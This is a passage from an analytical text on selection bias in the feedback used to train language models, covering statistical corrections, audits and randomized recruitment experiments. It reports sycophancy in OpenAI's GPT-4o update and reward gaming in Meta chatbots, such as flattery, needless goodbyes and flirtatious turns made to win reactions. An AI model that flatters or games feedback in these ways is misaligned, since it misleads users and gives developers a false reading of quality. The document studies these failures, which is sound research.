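When selection is well behaved, Frauen and colleagues' nonparametric method can rank language models without assuming a formula such as Bradley-Terry. It can also treat ties and verdicts that both responses are bad as separate outcomes, so analysts don't have to discard them.

For one pair of models, let Y be 1 if the first model wins and 0 otherwise, and let π(X) be the probability that a prompt with features X gets a judgment. The method first trains a model to predict the win rate m(X) from the prompts that have judgments. It then estimates the overall win rate as the average, over all prompts, of

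m(X) + [R / π(X)] × [Y − m(X)].

If a prompt has no judgment, R is 0 and the formula uses only the prediction. If it has one, the second term corrects the prediction, and the correction is larger when similar prompts rarely get judgments. In simulations, 95% confidence intervals from this method contained the true scores 85% to 97% of the time, compared with 5% to 20% for intervals based on predictions alone.

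These results rest on two assumptions. The first is positivity, which means that every comparison has some chance of being judged. Frauen and colleagues warn that estimates can become unstable if some pairs of models, prompts or groups of raters have very small selection probabilities. Suppose there are 100,000 prompts, and each prompt of a rare kind has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being judged. If the predicted win rate for that kind is 50%, a single judgment moves the overall estimate by 5 percentage points. They suggest standard remedies such as capping the weights, which makes estimates steadier but reduces the correction for rare prompts. If the probability is zero, the correction never applies, and the estimate for those prompts depends entirely on predictions from other prompts.

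The second assumption is that judgments are missing at random given X. When the researchers applied the method to data from Chatbot Arena, X contained a summary of the prompt's text and an estimate of its toxicity, but no traits of the user. The assumption fails if experts are more likely to vote than beginners and prefer different answers to similar questions. Frauen and colleagues say their correction can't remove the resulting bias, and propose that future work calculate a range of possible scores instead of a single one.

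### Auditing a random sample of prompts

A developer with access to its own logs can measure much of this selection directly. It can draw prompts at random from all traffic before filtering, generate two responses to each, have raters judge them, and compare the results with the training data.

With 1,000 independent judgments, the 95% margin of error for a win rate near 50% is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031,

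or about 3 points. If cautious responses win 60% of comparisons in the training data but 52% in the audit, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The audit would probably miss a difference of 2 points. The prompts are also informative before anyone judges them. If 10% of them are about health and the training data contain none, the developer has found a failure of positivity.

The margin of error assumes that the judgments are independent. If 50 raters each judge 20 prompts, and judgments by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, the margin grows to 4.3 points. Results for single topics are much less precise. A topic that makes up 10% of traffic supplies about 100 judgments, which gives a margin of about 10 points.

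A difference between the audit and the training data could also come from the raters or the models that wrote the responses. To isolate the effect of the prompts, the same raters should also judge a random sample of the training prompts, with responses from the same models as in the audit. Raters should not know which sample a prompt comes from. With 1,000 judgments in each sample, the margin of error for the difference is about 4.4 percentage points.

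Meta's experience shows why it helps to check more than one source of prompts. According to its reward models, the twelfth version of its character model beat the previous one 70.7% of the time on public traffic, but only 43.7% of the time on internal traffic. In a live test with users, the new version barely changed how many people engaged and reduced how much they engaged by 2.9%. A developer who checked only public traffic would have missed the warning in the internal result. Nie and colleagues blame excessive optimization against the reward model, so the gap between the two win rates doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts.

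Even a well-designed audit covers only what the developer logs. It misses chats that users have deleted or that contracts and privacy settings exclude. It also misses questions from people who don't use the chatbot, or who stopped asking about medicines because it always refused to answer. If the audit draws prompts before the privacy and safety filters are applied, raters may see personal or disturbing material. Replacing names and dates of birth with invented ones would protect users better than showing raters the originals, and would lose less information than deleting the prompts.

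Raters may also decline to judge some of the prompts. Suppose they judge 850 of the 1,000, and cautious responses win 52% of those. The win rate for the full sample could then be from 44% to 59%, depending on how raters would have judged the other 150. This range is much wider than the 3-point margin suggests, so the developer should report how many prompts went unjudged and on which topics. Following up with the raters who declined could narrow the range.

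## Feedback that users volunteer

Companies can also train on the ratings, reactions and comments that users of a deployed model volunteer. These users ask their own questions and may judge responses differently than a vendor's workers do. But users decide when to give feedback, and they rarely give it.

### How rare it is

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use at work. The 372 developers in their sample sent about 36,000 messages and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down about 200 times, a rate of 0.6%. 2% of conversations contained a rating. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1% of messages on Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, receive a "love" reaction, a heart that users add by pressing and holding a message.

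A few users may supply much of this feedback. Of the 526 ChatGPT users surveyed for *Constraining Participation* (2024), 23 said they give a thumbs rating every time they use it. People often misremember their own habits, but if these 23 are right and the other 503 rate one chat in a hundred, the 23 would supply about 82% of the ratings, assuming everyone has the same number of chats.

Users also express satisfaction or frustration in their follow-up messages. Nam and colleagues used a language model to look for such signs in the developers' follow-ups and found them in about 8% of all messages, 7% negative and 1% positive. They are over 13 times as common as thumbs ratings, but this feedback also has a selection problem, because about a third of conversations ended after one message and so had no follow-up. Some of those developers probably left because the first answer was good.

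Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled 109 public conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages, most of it negative. Their figure is much higher than Google's partly because they count a rephrased request as negative feedback, even if its tone is neutral. Praise was rare, and in conversations from Chatbot Arena, users often praised a model for going along with a harmful request. The prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than average in Chatbot Arena but of higher quality than average in WildChat, a collection of more everyday conversations. A developer who trained on praise would therefore get a different skew from each source.

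Thumbs and short comments also contain little detail. *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes them as noisy and skewed toward simply accepting or rejecting a response, and argues that researchers should ask why users rarely give more detail.

### When users react

Users react more at some points in a conversation than at others. Nie and colleagues found that users of Meta's AI characters often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but reacted to the concrete answer that followed. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favored wordy answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. In both cases, the model learned partly what users like and partly when they react, which is a matter of selection.

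The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varied greatly by type of use, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. Nie and colleagues found that this let reward models score responses by type of use instead of quality. A character could then get a bonus by turning an ordinary chat into a flirtatious one. If the prompt alone determined the type of use, this shortcut might do little harm, because all responses to a prompt would get the same bonus.

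Nie and colleagues publish no rates for these patterns, so the size of the distortions is unclear. The distortions were serious enough that Meta kept predicted reactions out of reinforcement learning and used them only as extra scores when choosing the best of several responses as examples for fine-tuning.

### Training on love reactions

A different team at Meta did use reactions in reinforcement learning. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million responses from Meta AI, 10% of which had received a love reaction. They labeled these 1 and all others 0, so a missing heart counted as a negative example even if the user was delighted. If users give hearts only to responses they like, the model is estimating

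P(love reaction) = P(user likes the response) × P(user reacts, if they like it).

A response can score well because of either factor. For instance, the model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, which users seldom reward with a heart.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot with different weights on this reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to the versions.

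| Weight on predicted love reactions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of love reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because assignment was random, the training very probably caused the increase in hearts. At the higher weight, about 1,280 messages per million received a heart, up from 1,000. The increase at the lower weight was smaller and is less certain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%.

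It is much less clear that users were more satisfied. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. If that ratio held, the extra goodbyes would raise the overall rate by only about 2%, so most of the 28% increase must have another cause. Han and colleagues noticed a more cheerful tone, which could make people like a response more or just make a heart seem like the natural reply. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, which fits Nie and colleagues' finding that clarifying questions get few reactions.

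Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in love reactions in live tests. But this only shows that the model can predict reactions. To check whether reactions reflect satisfaction, Han and colleagues compared them with whether new users were still active in their second week. The odds of staying were 8% higher for each 10-point increase in the share of love reactions on a user's first day. That is mildly encouraging, although people who are enthusiastic about AI may both give more love reactions and stay longer, whatever the quality of the responses.

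### Selection or taste in the sycophantic update

The best-known failure involving volunteered feedback is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admits that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

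This episode is not clear evidence of selection bias. OpenAI writes that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses, which is a claim about what raters like. If most users enjoy flattery, a model trained on ratings from every user would learn to flatter too.

Selection could produce the same ratings. Suppose 700 of 1,000 chats satisfy users, who rate 2% of the satisfying chats and 4% of the others. The developer receives 14 thumbs-up and 12 thumbs-down, so 54% of ratings are positive. A more flattering model could raise this to 67% in either of two ways:

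- It satisfies users in 800 chats, and their rating habits stay the same. The counts are then 16 and 8.
- It still satisfies users in only 700 chats, but they now rate 3.4% of those. The counts are then about 24 and 12.

Randomized requests for ratings could help tell these cases apart, but they would not solve the first one if users' satisfaction in the moment is a poor guide to what is good for them.

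OpenAI had also tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company's usual measures in such tests include thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Usage doesn't depend on anyone choosing to rate, so an increase would suggest that people really did like the model, but OpenAI does not report the results of each measure separately. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, and the company now says it should have paid more attention to them.

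Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for Claude conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't reflect their own values. In user feedback data, these conversations received thumbs-up at above-average rates. A preference model, which scores responses as a reward model does, also sometimes favored such responses on artificial prompts. This second test didn't depend on users volunteering ratings, so taste probably explains part of the pattern, although the preference model may have inherited biases from its training data.

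Volunteered feedback can also mislead developers about trends. The share of potentially harmful conversations in Claude's feedback data rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues note that the rise could reflect a change in which users give feedback. To check this, a developer would have to measure the same trend in a random sample of all conversations.

### A correction for thumbs ratings

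Morandi and Viswanathan proposed the most detailed correction for selection in thumbs ratings. As the example of 1,000 chats showed, we cannot work out from the counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down alone both how many chats were satisfying and how often users rate satisfying and unsatisfying chats. Their method therefore adds assumptions about users' rating habits.

The first step is to group chats by topic, using software that finds dense clusters of prompts with similar meanings. Each topic has its own satisfaction rate q, its own rating rate r for satisfying chats, and a response ratio κ, which is the rating rate for unsatisfying chats divided by r. A share q × r of chats should then get a thumbs-up, and a share (1 − q) × r × κ should get a thumbs-down.

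The method also needs priors, which describe how plausible each value is before the analyst looks at the ratings. The prior for r is centered on 7%, with a range of about 4% to 12%, and the prior for κ is centered on 2.5, with a range of about 1.4 to 4.6. Both ranges extend one standard deviation either side of the center on a logarithmic scale. The prior for q is weak, so it doesn't strongly favor any value, but it links the topics, which makes the estimates more stable for topics with few ratings. Finally, the method averages the topics' satisfaction rates, weighted by each topic's share of all chats.

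Suppose a topic has 1,000 chats, 42 thumbs-up and 70 thumbs-down, so 37.5% of ratings are positive. Several combinations fit these counts exactly.

| Rating rate for satisfying chats (r) | Satisfaction (q) | Response ratio (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 8.8 |
| 7% | 60% | 2.5 |
| 14% | 30% | 0.7 |

The middle row matches the centers of both priors. The other two rows require a response ratio about two standard deviations from the center of its prior, so they are much less plausible under the model. The model's estimate will be near 60%, with a wide interval.

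Morandi and Viswanathan tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored AI responses from 1 to 10. They took 20,000 responses to 5,000 prompts and treated scores of 7 or more as satisfying, which made the true satisfaction rate 62.5%. They then simulated which responses users would rate. They assigned each topic a random rating rate of 2% to 12% for satisfying responses and a random response ratio of 1 to 10.

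| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 62.5% | |
| Raw share of thumbs-up | 26.2% | |
| Inverse-probability weighting by topic | 37.9% | |
| Basic model: satisfaction doesn't affect rating within a topic | 36.4% | 33.1–39.5% |
| Rating rates differ by satisfaction but not by topic | 84.7% | 83.2–86.0% |
| Rating rates differ by both, with weak priors | 30.0% | 14.0–52.7% |
| Rating rates differ by both, with informed priors | 54.8% | 37.6–72.0% |

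Only the informed model's interval contains the true value. Inverse-probability weighting, the method used earlier for everyday and coding prompts, corrects for differences between topics but not for dissatisfied users rating more often within a topic. The model that assumes the same rating habits in every topic overcorrects and gives a narrow interval around the wrong value.

The result held when Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the simulation 50 times with new rating habits. The informed model's interval contained the true value every time, and the basic model's never did. The informed intervals were typically about 40 points wide. A developer could use one to reject the raw figure of 26%, but probably not to tell whether a new model was 5 points better than the old one.

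### How far to trust the correction

The simulation favored the informed model. It drew rating rates uniformly between 2% and 12%, so they averaged 7%, which is also the center of the model's prior. The prior for the response ratio was close too, centered on 2.5 when the simulator's median was about 3.2. The 50 runs therefore show that the method works when its assumptions about rating habits are roughly right, but not how well it works when they are wrong.

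A bad prior could make the corrected figure less accurate than the raw one. Suppose users rate only 0.7% of satisfying chats, which is more in line with Google's logs, and a topic has 10,000 chats, 42 thumbs-up and 70 thumbs-down. If the response ratio is 2.5, true satisfaction is again 60%. But under the default priors, ignoring the weak one on satisfaction, the most plausible combination that fits these counts has satisfaction at only about 25%. The raw figure of 37.5% is closer to the truth.

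Morandi and Viswanathan do advise developers to recenter the priors on their own rating counts. The difficulty is that a dashboard does not show the response ratio. It shows

thumbs-down / thumbs-up = κ × (1 − q) / q,

which mixes the response ratio with the satisfaction rate that the developer wants to estimate. They suggest assuming for this step that q is 50%. The center for r is then twice the thumbs-up rate, and the center for κ is the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up. But whatever the overall counts are, those two centers together imply that satisfaction is 50%. The priors are loose and the topics differ, so the final estimate can move away from 50%, but this is still a pull toward an answer that the developer assumed.

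They reply that the priors are wide enough to cover the error if satisfaction is between 30% and 70%, and that no commercial product is likely to fall outside that range. But the estimate for the real deployment described earlier was 83%, which implies a response ratio of about 9.5. The dashboard method would center the prior on 1.9, so the implied ratio would be 2.6 standard deviations from the center.

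The prior also assumes that dissatisfied users rate more often. When Morandi and Viswanathan removed that tendency from the simulation, the informed model was off by 12.5 points, compared with 0.2 for inverse-probability weighting and 2.5 for the raw average. As the largest possible response ratio rose from 3 to 30, the informed model's error stayed between 4 and 13 points, while the raw average's grew from 18 to 43. The informed model is the better choice if complaints are strongly overrepresented, but a developer needs outside evidence that they are. The Yahoo listeners described earlier more often said that they rate songs they love than songs they hate, so in some products satisfied users may rate more often.

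Another weakness is that the clustering step left out 49% of the responses because their prompts did not belong to any dense topic. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that forcing unusual prompts into topics would make the estimates less reliable, which is reasonable. But a developer usually wants to know about all chats. If the informed estimate of 54.8% applies to the remaining 51%, satisfaction across all chats could range from 28% to 77%. People with unusual questions may well be less satisfied, since models have probably seen fewer examples like theirs.

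The test also used GPT-4's scores in place of users' opinions, and the simulated users rated 16.7% of responses, far more than real users do. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend checking the estimate against a small set of chats that people have judged directly. If those chats are a random sample, the developer could also estimate the response ratio from them, which would be a much better basis for the prior than the dashboard.

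### Learning from copied responses

A log of copied responses contains only positive judgments, unlike thumbs ratings, which include some negative ones. Han and colleagues treated responses without a heart as negative. Wang and colleagues instead try to estimate how likely the user is to have liked each uncopied response. Their method, ImplicitRM, defines four groups by whether the user liked the response and whether they were inclined to copy it, the two conditions for copying described earlier.

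| | Would copy if they liked it | Would not copy anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the response | Copied | Not copied |
| Dislikes the response | Not copied | Not copied |

Two small neural networks read a numerical summary of the prompt and response. One estimates p, the probability that the user likes the response, and the other estimates t, the probability that the user would copy it if they liked it. Suppose p is 0.6 and t is 0.5. The user copies the response with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the user doesn't copy it, the probability that they liked it anyway is

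0.6 × (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.43.

Training then counts the uncopied response as 43% liked and 57% disliked, updates both networks and repeats the calculation. The network that estimates p becomes the reward model.

Wang and colleagues prove that this training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities for the four groups are correct. This condition is hard to meet because the log determines only the product of p and t. If p were 0.5 and t were 0.6, users would still copy 30% of the time, but the probability that they liked an uncopied response would be 29% instead of 43%. Swapping the two networks' estimates throughout would fit the log equally well. Something else has to separate liking from copying, such as the design of the networks or what the underlying language model has already learned about good responses.

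The method also assumes that p and t are independent for a given prompt and response. This assumption fails if people who love a response are more likely to copy it than people who find it merely acceptable. In addition, it counts every copy as approval, although someone might copy a bad answer to complain about it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that accidental clicks could cause similar errors.

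ImplicitRM was tested on three preference datasets, with some of the positive labels hidden to imitate users who like a response but don't copy it. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained.

| Dataset | Uncopied responses treated as disliked | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
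| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from no longer assuming that users disliked every response they didn't copy. Several older methods also avoid this assumption, and ImplicitRM's lead over the best of them is small but consistent. Its adjustment for differences in copying habits seems to matter, because R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.79 to 0.65 when Wang and colleagues stopped the second network from learning.

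The improvement carried over to language models trained with the reward models. Wang and colleagues used the reward models to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, then had another AI model judge the safety of its responses. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the safety score was 0.84 with the reward model that treated uncopied responses as disliked, 0.91 with the best competing method and 0.93 with ImplicitRM.

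However, the simulated users gave feedback far more often than users of real products do. Wang and colleagues varied the share of liked responses that users copied, but never set it below 10%. In comparison, 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a love reaction, so if users like half of the messages, they give a love reaction to only one liked message in 500, though copying may be more common than love reactions.

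## Detecting selection by randomizing recruitment

The corrections for thumbs ratings and copied responses depend on assumptions about who gives feedback. A developer that controls recruitment can instead get direct evidence by randomly dividing potential raters into groups, called arms, and offering one arm more pay or more reminders. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average, even in unmeasured traits. If one arm responds more often and has a different win rate, willingness to respond must be related to preference.

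In *Selection in Surveys* (2021; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026), Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues explain this test and try it on a Norwegian survey for which they also had official records. No published study appears to have run the test on AI feedback, so the examples below that involve raters are invented.

### A two-arm example

Suppose a developer invites users to judge one pair of responses, and randomly offers them a small or a large reward.

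| | Small reward | Large reward |
|---|---|---|
| Share of invited users who respond | 20% | 40% |
| Recorded win rate of response A | 60% | 56% |
| Share of invited users who respond and prefer A | 12% | 22.4% |

If willingness to respond had nothing to do with preferences, the two win rates would differ only by chance. The table also reveals what the extra raters think. For every 1,000 people invited, the large reward adds 200 raters, 104 of whom prefer A. Their win rate is therefore

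(0.40 × 56% − 0.20 × 60%) / (0.40 − 0.20) = 52%.

Besides random assignment, the test requires that the reward change how many people respond but not what they answer. The second condition would fail if, for example, better-paid raters read the responses more carefully. The 52% figure also requires that everyone who would respond for the small reward would respond for the large one. That is usually reasonable, although payment might put off a few people who would have helped for free.

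The test needs many raters. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 60% and 56% at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.56 × 0.44) / 0.04² ≈ 2,400

independent respondents in each arm. At these response rates, it would have to invite 12,000 people to the first arm and 6,000 to the second. The 52% would still have a margin of error of about 4.4 points. Smaller studies can easily miss selection. Dutz and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier study that had used incentives in this way and found little sign of selection. For all but one variable, it had too little data to detect differences large enough to matter.

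Even a large study provides no direct evidence about people who would not take part for either reward. In the example, they make up 60% of those invited, so the population win rate could be anywhere from 22%, if none of them prefer A, to 82%, if all of them do.

To narrow that range, the developer has to assume something about the users who did not respond. The first fifth of users to respond preferred A 60% of the time, and the next fifth, the extra raters, preferred it 52% of the time. If the remaining users resemble the extra raters, A's overall win rate is 54% and A wins. If preference for A instead keeps falling by 8 points per fifth, the remaining fifths prefer A 44%, 36% and 28% of the time, the overall win rate is 44%, and B wins. The test can therefore detect selection without determining which response most users prefer.

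### Pay and bias in the Norwegian survey

In April 2020, Norway's national statistics agency invited a random sample of 10,000 adults to take a survey about how the COVID-19 lockdown had affected their work. Dutz and colleagues analyzed the 92% whom the agency asked to respond online. The agency randomly assigned each person a 0%, 1%, 5%, 7% or 10% chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110 if they participated. It also had employment and earnings records for everyone invited, including those who never responded.

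| | No reward | 1% or 5% chance | 7% or 10% chance | Everyone invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took part | 45.7% | 47.5% | 51.6% | |
| Average monthly earnings before lockdown (records) | $3,666 | $3,820 | $4,030 | $3,096 |
| Employed before lockdown (records) | 62.9% | 66.0% | 67.5% | 56.7% |
| Became furloughed or unemployed (survey answers) | 3.4% | 4.7% | 6.8% | |
| Applied for unemployment benefits (survey answers) | 7.5% | 8.7% | 10.4% | |

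An analyst with only the survey answers would have detected selection, because the answers differed between arms by more than chance would normally produce. The assumption that pay doesn't change a person's answers also looks sound here, since about 98% of participants' answers on unemployment benefits matched the records, and the rate was nearly the same in every arm.

In the arm with the best chance of a reward, 58% of survey participants had a job after the lockdown began. Comparing this with the true rate of 57% before the lockdown would suggest that employment had hardly changed, but the records show that it fell by 7 points.

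Larger rewards raised participation but did not reduce the bias. Participants' average earnings were 18% too high in the arm with no reward and 30% too high in the arm with the largest. Some of that increase was luck, because the people invited to the largest-reward arm, including those who declined, had earned about $3,305 a month on average, compared with $3,026 in the no-reward arm. When participants are compared with everyone invited to the same arm, the bias grew only from about $640 to $725.

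Chance may also have contributed to the gap in survey answers. Among everyone invited, including people who did not take part, employment fell by about 9.5 points in the largest-reward arm and 6.5 points in the arm with no reward. Participation therefore can't explain that difference. A developer can make such chance differences between arms less likely if it groups users by past usage and ratings, then randomizes within each group.

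Weighting by measured traits gave mixed results. Weighting by traits of people's municipalities, such as median income and unemployment, made little difference. Weighting by age, gender, schooling and immigration status removed about half of the bias in earnings in the arm with no reward. But in the largest-reward arm, the same weights moved the estimated share of people who lost their employment from 11.2% to 13.7%, further from the true figure of 9.1%. Immigrants took part less often and lost their jobs more often, so giving them extra weight raised the estimate.

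### People who decline and people who never see the invitation

Reminders and pay for participating changed the sample in opposite directions. People who took part only after a reminder on April 27 had lower earnings than those who took part earlier, while people attracted by the pay had higher earnings.

Dutz and colleagues explain this with a model in which a person has to clear two hurdles. Let S be the period in which someone first sees an invitation, and let V be that person's reluctance to take part, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone offered reward z takes part by period t only if

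S ≤ t and V ≤ η(z),

where η(z) is the highest level of reluctance that the reward can overcome. A larger reward raises η(z), while a reminder gives people another chance to see the invitation. With two periods and two levels of reward, the model divides the population into five groups.

| Group | Share of population | Average monthly earnings before lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| Takes part early, with or without a reward | 38% | $3,746 |
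| Takes part early, but only for the larger reward | 5% | $6,766 |
| Takes part after the late reminder, with or without a reward | 7% | $3,244 |
| Takes part after the late reminder, but only for the larger reward | 1% | Too few people to estimate well |
| Never takes part | 48% | Not identified from participants |

The estimate of $6,766 is very uncertain, with a standard error of $1,900. Applying the formula from the two-arm example to everyone the larger reward attracted gives them a pre-lockdown employment rate of 102%, which is impossible and shows how noisy such estimates can be.

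The model explains why the reward alone was a poor guide to the earnings of the people still missing. The records imply that those who did not take part even for the larger reward had earned only about $2,500. Assuming instead that earnings keep rising with reluctance to take part puts the population's average between $5,813 and $8,463, far above the true $3,096. Many of those still missing may never have seen the invitation, in which case no reward could have persuaded them.

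The two hurdles alone do not narrow the range of possible averages. Dutz and colleagues also assume that reluctance is unrelated to when people see the invitation, that each has a separate effect on earnings, and that 40% of people never see the invitation. They chose the 40% figure after consulting the agency's survey researchers.

With these assumptions and a straight-line effect of reluctance, the 2022 version of the paper estimates average earnings before the lockdown at $4,171 to $4,376. This is much more accurate than relying on pay alone, but less accurate than the uncorrected $3,666 from the arm with no reward. A 2025 revision, which also adjusts for measured traits, puts the average at about $3,368. This is encouraging, but Dutz and colleagues developed the model after seeing where simpler methods disagreed with the records, so the same records are not an independent test of it.

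### Intensive follow-up

Instead of extrapolating to people who don't respond, a developer can pursue some of them. Of the 12,000 people offered the small reward in the two-arm example, 9,600 do not respond. Suppose the developer picks 300 of these at random, contacts them repeatedly and offers them much more money. If 240 answer and half of them prefer A, the estimated win rate for the population is

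0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 50% = 52%.

The margin of error is about 5 points. This method is the double sampling described earlier for medical records. It assumes that the 240 who answered resemble the 60 who still did not, and that the extra effort didn't change anyone's answer. Without the first assumption, the estimate could be anywhere from 44% to 60%, which is still much narrower than the 22% to 82% range left by the larger reward.

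The follow-up has to reach most of the people selected. If only half of them answered, the range would be 40 points wide instead of 16. Partial efforts may not help at all, as happened in the Norwegian survey. J-PAL, a research center that publishes guidance on field studies, used to advise researchers to reduce bias by raising the response rate in a subsample and giving that subsample more weight. According to Dutz and colleagues, J-PAL changed this advice in response to their findings.

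### Extrapolating from late responders

Late responders are a cheaper source of information, since many survey systems already record when each person answered. *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb, 2026) treats each additional request much as the two-arm example treats a larger reward. It compares people who answer the first request with those who need a second, then extrapolates the difference to people who never answer.

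This method does not require randomization, but it adds other assumptions. People's answers must not change with time or because of the reminder, and their willingness to respond to a given number of requests must stay the same. Extending the pattern to people who never answer requires a further assumption about its shape. Harris and colleagues use a standard model in which hidden reluctance and the factors that drive the answer follow bell curves. The estimate depends more on that assumed shape when more people never respond. They applied the model to a survey about students' plans to become entrepreneurs, to which only about 15% responded.

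Randomizing the number of reminders would not prevent users' opinions from changing over time. A user who praises a chatbot's code on Monday may discover on Wednesday that it doesn't work. A difference between early and late ratings would then reflect what users had learned as well as which users responded at each time. Asking people to compare two fixed responses would reduce this problem.

Harris and colleagues also tried their method on the Norwegian survey, using data they reconstructed from published averages for people who received no reward. The table compares four of the six outcomes.

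| | Earnings before lockdown | Employed before lockdown | Lost over 20% of earnings | Lost employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official records | $3,096 | 56.7% | 14.8% | 9.1% |
| Participants, uncorrected | $3,668 | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Late-responder method | $3,197 | 51.7% | 11.6% | 2.6% |
| Two-hurdle model, 2025 revision | $3,368 | 58.8% | 14.2% | 9.1% |

The late-responder method did well on earnings because late responders earned less than early ones, and people who never responded earned less still. It could not correct the estimate of lost employment, since early and late responders lost employment at the same rate. This failure may be partly due to the inputs. The group averages used for the reconstruction imply that 3% of participants lost their employment, but elsewhere Dutz and colleagues report 7.9% for the same arm.

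Another explanation, which Harris and colleagues raise, is that people who have had a bad experience may especially resist surveys about it. They recommend caution with rare or negative outcomes. The same problem could affect chatbot ratings if the most dissatisfied users stop using the chatbot and ignore every reminder. The developer would then learn little about those users from the people who respond late.

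In this survey, reminders made the sample more like the people who were missing, while pay made it less like them. This could not have been known without the records. A developer could randomize both reminders and pay, but should be wary of extrapolating from either if their effects go in opposite directions.

### How developers could run the test

The closest parallel to user feedback is an Airbnb experiment analyzed in *More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021). Airbnb randomly offered guests a coupon to review listings that had no reviews yet. The coupon produced more reviews, and these tended to be more negative than those in the control group. This suggests that guests who review without a reward are more satisfied than those who need one, unless the coupon changed what people wrote. Morandi and Viswanathan's correction for thumbs ratings assumes the opposite pattern, so a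 developer would do better to measure the direction of the selection bias in its own product than to assume it.

Some AI products already ask for ratings at random. Kapa's AI assistant shows a survey after 4% of questions, then doesn't survey that user again for 30 days, according to Kapa's *User satisfaction* page. Anthropic lets users of Claude Code, its coding agent, set the probability that a feedback survey appears. Both methods randomize who gets asked, but people still decide whether to answer. To test for selection, a company would also have to vary something that changes the response rate among the people it asks.

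Random display can also produce an unbalanced sample. At 4% per question, someone who asks one question a month has a 4% chance of seeing the survey that month, while an eligible user who asks 50 has an 87% chance. The 30-day pause then makes each of the heavy user's questions less likely to be followed by a survey. As a result, the sample doesn't represent users equally or questions equally. The company can correct for this with weights because it sets the display rules.

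For paid raters, a developer could randomly advertise different rates for the same task. To keep pay from affecting how carefully people work, it could tell everyone who accepts that they will receive the highest rate. Differences in ratings between the groups would mostly reflect who accepted. The developer could also check whether the groups do equally well on pairs with an obvious right answer.

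Most pairs in preference data get only one judgment, so developers usually can't compare win rates pair by pair. They can instead randomly assign pairs to raters in both arms and compare how often each arm chooses the more cautious response, or the longer one. If each rater judges 20 pairs and the correlation between a rater's judgments is 0.05, as in the prompt audit, developers need about 4,700 judgments per arm, from roughly 235 raters, instead of the 2,400 they would need if the judgments were independent.

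For ordinary users, the developer could vary both the reward and the visibility of the request. One arm would get the usual rating buttons, another a prominent pop-up, a third the buttons with a reward, and a fourth the pop-up with a reward. The pop-up would reach people who never notice the buttons, and the reward would appeal to people who notice them but don't bother. The developer should announce the reward only after the chat ends, or users may start extra chats to earn it. Users in every arm should answer the same question at the same point in the chat. Otherwise, the developer can't tell selection from the effect of the question's wording or timing.

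Low response rates make these experiments large. At the 0.6% rating rate in Nam and colleagues' logs, an arm with only the usual buttons would need about 400,000 messages to collect 2,400 ratings. But severe selection can be detected with far fewer. If 40% of ratings are positive with the buttons and 67% with a pop-up, about 50 independent ratings per arm would be enough to detect the difference, and the button arm would need about 8,300 messages to collect them. The developer should assign whole users to arms, because one person's ratings are not independent and a pop-up in one chat could affect how that person rates the next.

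A survey with randomized incentives need not cost more than an ordinary one, since researchers can randomize money they would have spent on incentives anyway, as the Becker Friedman Institute notes in its summary of the Norwegian study. Dutz and colleagues reviewed papers published in five leading economics journals from 2015 to 2020. About half of the surveys that researchers ran themselves offered incentives, but only two papers assigned them at random.

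## Estimating hidden bias from population benchmarks

Randomized recruitment requires a new experiment, but a developer that already has its data can compare its raters with outside figures for the target population. The ideal benchmark would be that population's win rate, which developers rarely have. Benchmarks for people's traits are much easier to find, since census data include age and education, and a company's own records describe all its users.

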